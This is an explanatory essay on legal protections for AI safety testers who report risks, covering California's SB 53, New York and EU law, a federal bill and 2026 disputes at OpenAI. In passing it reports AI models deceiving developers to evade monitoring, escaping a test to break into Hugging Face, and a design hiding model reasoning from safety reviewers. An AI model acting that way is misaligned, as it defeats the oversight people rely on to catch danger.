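Reporting outside the company normally makes sense only after the company has rejected an objection or left it unanswered until days before the launch. An employee can reasonably skip the internal steps if people are in immediate danger, or if the complaint is against the executives who would hear it. California's law on frontier AI doesn't require anyone to complain internally first.

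For an employee in California, the best recipient of a report is usually the state's attorney general, who alone can seek fines from a developer that breaks California's AI law. A federal body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more people who can understand an evaluation. The SEC is the right place for evidence that a company misled its investors. A journalist can alert the public faster than any of them, but California's AI law doesn't protect an employee who talks to the press.

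The employee should bring the dated objection, the executive's reply and the signed test plan, and leave out anything that would help an attacker. An investigator needs to know that testers made 900 attempts instead of 3,000, but not which questions they used. Seeing a lawyer first would also help, because these laws differ in ways few engineers would expect.

### What happens to people who report

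Most whistleblowers try their employer first. The SEC pays rewards for tips about securities violations, and according to its 2017 report on the programme, almost 83% of the insiders it had rewarded had first raised the problem internally or knew that their superiors were aware of it. These insiders may not be typical, because their tips led to successful cases.

Many employees who report misconduct suffer for it. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees publicly named as having exposed a fraud, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. In a 2020 survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 79% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had faced retaliation, up from 44% in 2017.

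Both figures probably overstate the risk for an ordinary report. The fraud study couldn't include people who stayed anonymous or settled quietly. The survey let employees judge what counted as retaliation, and it included slights such as being ignored by a manager. Neither covers AI companies, where there have been too few public cases to calculate a rate. Even so, testers have to decide whether to speak based on what they expect to happen, and they will have heard about the people who lost their jobs.

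### The disputes of 2024

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. By refusing, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing such promises and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them much, because those laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated", according to a passage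 quoted by LawAI, a legal research group.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the SEC that they had complained about the company's severance and confidentiality agreements, which they said could penalise anyone who warned federal regulators. A spokesperson answered that OpenAI had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) also quotes the company as saying that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any authority. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to OpenAI asking for proof. In the letter, he also raised the hurried testing of GPT-4o.

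OpenAI's concession settled the question of the shares, but it didn't give employees a legal right to warn about dangers that involved no violation of the law. Lawmakers in California and in Congress began considering such a right the following year.

### What SB 53 protects

California enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it added a chapter on whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code.

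That chapter protects only a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, changes or gets into a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death, injury or damage to property;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which kills or injures someone;
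- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A covered employee can report two things. The first is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight. Information that is already publicly available in much the same form doesn't count.

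The second is a violation of the AI law itself, which is often easier to establish and requires no minimum number of casualties. A large developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

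The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows one of these things, so an employee who makes an honest and sensible mistake is still protected. The report must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The Office of Emergency Services accepts reports of incidents from the public, but it isn't on that list, so a tester who reported there would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

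### The anonymous channel and what directors hear

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. To use it, an employee only has to believe in good faith that there is a danger or violation. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses. This improves on OpenAI's hotline policy, which lets the Compliance team decide whether a safety concern goes to the board. But a report made just after a quarterly update can wait three months for the next, and the company may have released the model by then. The channel therefore can't substitute for an escalation procedure whose deadlines are set in days.

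### What an employee can win

SB 53 is more generous once a covered employee gets to court. The employee first has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the employee has to meet, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate and independent reasons.

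A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The employee must show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend the order, which matters because a lawsuit could outlast several generations of models. The company can still discipline the employee for something unrelated. An employee who wins can recover legal fees and use any remedies available under other laws.

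The attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework or certain other duties. For OpenAI or Anthropic, the investigation before a fine matters more than the fine itself. From 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of employees' reports, which should give the first official count of how often people use the law.

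### A red-team lead, a contractor and an engineer

Suppose the red team from the earlier example got three days of testing instead of ten, and the company released the model without the evidence its framework required. The head of the red team is clearly responsible for assessing the risk. She can tell the attorney general that the company broke its own framework, without having to show that the model might kill 50 people. If the company then fires her, it has to prove that it would have fired her even if she hadn't reported it.

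Her strongest evidence is the framework and the signed test plan. A vaguer framework would be harder to violate, so it would give employees less protection. If it said only that the company would carry out "appropriate testing", she would have to argue that three days was inappropriate, and the company could find an expert who disagreed.

A freelance biologist on the same team who reported the same thing would probably not be covered, however dangerous the model, because SB 53 refers to an employee. For the same reason, embedded evaluators from METR or Apollo Research depend mainly on their contracts. The biologist could argue that the company had wrongly classed them as a contractor, but they would first have to win a dispute about employment status. Someone employed by a staffing agency has a better argument, since the definition doesn't say whose employee the person must be.

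The third person is an engineer who maintains the computers that run the tests and notices that an executive has cut a test from three weeks to one. The framework doesn't require that test, and the company hasn't lied about it. The engineer probably isn't a covered employee. Even if he were, he could show only that the company knows less than it might, not that there is a specific danger to more than 50 people. SB 53 probably wouldn't prohibit the company from firing him for telling the attorney general.

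His position improves if he reads the company's published documents before reporting. If the safety report implied that the full test took place, the company may have broken the law by making a misleading statement. He could then use section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects any employee in California who reports lawbreaking to the government or internally. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes this older section as the most important existing protection for people at frontier AI companies. Its main gap is serious dangers that break no law, which it doesn't cover.

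### New York and the European Union

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which the state broadened in 2022, already protects employees who warn about conduct by their employer that they reasonably believe breaks a law or poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The law doesn't require the danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths. It also covers former employees and individual contractors. Before telling a public body, the person must normally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer, although there are exceptions, including for imminent danger.

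The European Union's whistleblower directive covers employees, freelancers, job applicants and several other groups. It has applied to violations of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. Companies must acknowledge a report within seven days and say what they are doing about it within three months. If someone who made a report is later dismissed, the employer must prove that the dismissal was not retaliation. They can also go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

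The EU's whistleblower directive protects only reports of lawbreaking, but a badly shortened test may itself be illegal in Europe, because the AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. However, the directive works through the laws of the member states, and most employees of the large AI companies work in the United States. A tester in San Francisco can't count on the directive or on New York's law.

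| Rule | Red-team lead | Freelance contractor | Engineer who reports a shortened test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, for a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act | Probably not | Probably not |
| California's section 1102.5 | Yes, for lawbreaking | Probably not | Only with reasonable cause to believe the company broke a law |
| New York's section 740 | Yes, for lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger | Yes | Only if he reasonably believes the company broke a law or created such a danger |
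| EU directive and AI Act | Yes, for breaches of the AI Act | Yes | Yes, if he has good grounds to think the test fell short of the act |
| Federal bill (not law) | Yes, for lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger | Yes, on most readings | Much as in New York |

### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. Like New York's law, it would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger, but it would also cover threats to national security. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that they could get their job back and double their lost wages. A company couldn't use an employment contract or compulsory arbitration to take these rights away.

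According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill covers independent contractors as well as current and former employees. Sayidali and colleagues say the protection of contractors comes from a later version, which Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, compared the bill with best practice and found that it already did well. AIWI asked Congress to pass the bill, preferably after closing some remaining gaps.

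Congress had not passed the bill by early November. In late September, Grassley tried to speed it through by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The defence bill was still under negotiation at the start of December, so the amendment still had some chance. Otherwise the bill lapses when a new Congress meets in January, and someone will have to introduce it again.

The new Congress may be more receptive to federal protection for AI whistleblowers. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, won a seat in the House and wants such protection, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Democrats will control Congress while a Republican holds the White House. A new federal law could also weaken SB 53 by overriding parts of it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a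 report that a Democratic rewrite of one major AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override only state laws less strict than itself.

### Is California's protection too narrow?

Critics of SB 53 object most to how many people it leaves out. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) says that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards. An analysis by the California Legislature describes an earlier version that protected "an employee" without requiring the person to work on risk.

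Under the narrower wording, a company that breaks up its safety team could reduce the number of protected people without meaning to silence anyone. A researcher who moves from a testing group to a product group may stop being a covered employee, even though she knows exactly which tests the company used to run. She could still report lawbreaking under section 1102.5, but not a danger that broke no law.

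The other complaint is that the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion comes too late. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who had foreseen that OpenAI's models could escape a test and break into Hugging Face. It isn't clear that any American law would have protected that person for warning the government. Under SB 53, they would have needed reasonable cause to expect a disaster far larger than the one that happened, or evidence that OpenAI was breaking its framework.

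In its findings, the legislature gave some reasons for keeping the law limited. It called for "targeted interventions" that balance the benefits of AI against its risks and avoid burdening smaller companies. It also warned that employees' reports may contain information that could threaten public safety, which is why the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. The short list of recipients serves the same purpose. If the law protected employees who sent details of a weak safeguard to anyone, some of those details would reach people who wanted to exploit it.

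That is a good reason to limit who may receive a report, but a much weaker reason to limit who may make one, because an infrastructure engineer who writes to the attorney general creates no more danger than a red-team lead who does the same. The requirement of reasonable cause already addresses most of the concern companies might have about unhappy employees presenting every disagreement as a safety warning.

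The amendments also helped employees in one respect, by widening the kinds of wrongdoing they can report. In the earlier version, an employee reporting wrongdoing rather than a danger needed evidence of false or misleading statements about risk. The final law covers any violation of the AI act, including a failure to follow the framework. If a company launches a model after a shortened test, this change may help its testers more than a lower casualty threshold would.

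### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also taken part in the investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

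The dismissals followed a leak. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. The subject was sensitive because safety researchers read a model's written reasoning to see what it intends to do, and competitors want to know how OpenAI designs its models. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who was helping METR read the logs of the attack. A week later, the company fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

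OpenAI said its investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders said there had been a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising one. The company told NPR that all three had broken the rules more than once. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also said the problem went beyond their contact with an outside evaluation group.

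The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said he had permission to talk to Greenblatt, and had removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. The proposal asked AI companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

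Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's e-mail, which the company had given her access to for recruiting. She says that she had asked for the access to be removed but the IT department failed to act, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. A spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, but OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what the problem was.

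### The letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that staff couldn't tell where the limits were if conduct that had been normal a month earlier could get them fired. They asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to avoid designs that make models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

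OpenAI's leaders said they strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but this didn't answer the complaint about the dismissals. The researchers had feared that the company would use the dismissals to end its partnerships with outside evaluators. Instead, it signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November, although the access was narrower than Altman had promised. Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight existed.

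Nobody outside OpenAI has enough evidence to decide who is right. The company has a fair reason to keep personnel matters private, but it is asking people to trust an investigation they can't read. The researchers' denials are more specific than the company's statement, but the researchers have a strong interest in clearing their names and may not know everything the investigators found.

### Telling a safety motive from a breach of confidence

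The same message can be both a safety warning and a leak. If Balesni wanted an outside expert to help prevent a dangerous design, he had to tell that expert something about the risk, and that information could be confidential even if his motive was sincere. A real breach of the rules also doesn't prove that the company fired someone for it, because executives may overlook the same breach by an employee who has never annoyed them.

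Korbak had argued internally that METR needed more access. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Both positions were reasonable. Anyone who argued for more access would also talk to METR a lot and so have more chances to disclose too much, which makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI was reacting to his argument or to a disclosure.

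Disappearing messages make the uncertainty worse, because once they are gone, neither the company nor an innocent employee can prove whether they contained secrets. Korbak correctly calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal for this work.

SB 53 would help only indirectly if one of the three sued. All of them could plausibly claim to be covered employees, but the law doesn't protect disclosures to METR or Greenblatt. Whoever sued would therefore have to show that OpenAI fired them partly for warnings they had given their own superiors. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Its best evidence would be a written rule that it had also enforced against people who never raised a safety concern.

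The researchers say that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". OpenAI says its policies were clear. A short written permission at the start of the investigation would have prevented much of the argument. It might read:

> You may discuss the logs of this incident with the four METR researchers named below, but only on the company's Slack. Don't discuss model designs. If you're unsure, ask the named contact, who will answer within one working day. If you share something by mistake, report it within a day, and we won't dismiss you for an honest first mistake. Nothing here limits your right to contact a public authority or the board.

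With such a rule, Korbak would have known whether he could use Signal, and the company would have had a record of the conversations. A similar rule for Wang could have required IT to remove unneeded access to an inbox within a week. These rules can keep ordinary contact with evaluators from looking like evidence of a leak, though they can't reveal whether someone secretly leaked a document.

Executives could write the rule so strictly that it becomes another restriction on testing. If Glaese had to approve every conversation, an employee could hardly ask an outsider whether Glaese had given the team enough time. The named contact should be someone who doesn't report to the executives responsible for the launch, such as an adviser to the board's safety committee.

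Dismissals for apparently unrelated conduct raise the same difficulty. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections were unrelated. A company could make such decisions more credible by having an independent person review the dismissal of anyone who has recently filed a safety objection. The reviewer could examine the confidential evidence and report whether it supported the stated reason, without publishing it.

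### Resigning in protest

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, days after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack. He warned publicly that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. The warning spread widely, and Dario Amodei and Sam Altman soon endorsed slowing the most advanced research so that safety work could keep up. His resignation got more attention than a July letter in which more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for something similar while keeping their jobs. But Coxon wasn't solely responsible for the endorsements, since they also followed that letter and public alarm over the attack.

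On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to follow in his essay "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". There is a good case for leaving. A respected safety team makes a company look more careful, which helps it recruit staff and reassure governments even when executives ignore the team's advice. Resigning also takes personal sacrifice, which gives outsiders reason to believe that the concern is sincere.

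The case for staying is that somebody has to run the tests. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own staff found that the model misbehaved, which they couldn't have done if they had left in the spring. If everyone who worries about catastrophic risk resigns, the company will replace them with people who worry less. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had more reason than most to tell their colleagues to quit, but their letter instead urges them to keep holding OpenAI to its mission.

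Whether safety staff should stay or resign depends on the job. An evaluator who can still get a test extended or a restriction recorded is probably more useful inside the company. Someone whose name lends weight to safety reports they can't influence is helping the company's reputation more than safety. If executives ask a tester to sign a conclusion the tester believes is false, the tester should refuse, and resign if the company insists.

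Employees who plan to leave are safer reporting to the attorney general before they give notice, because SB 53 refers to employees and doesn't mention former ones. A federal bill would clearly cover former employees, but it isn't law. The resignation letter can then serve the same purpose as a departing auditor's statement by naming the test that leadership cut and the conclusion the company can no longer support. Directors can investigate those specifics much more easily than a general warning about the company's culture.
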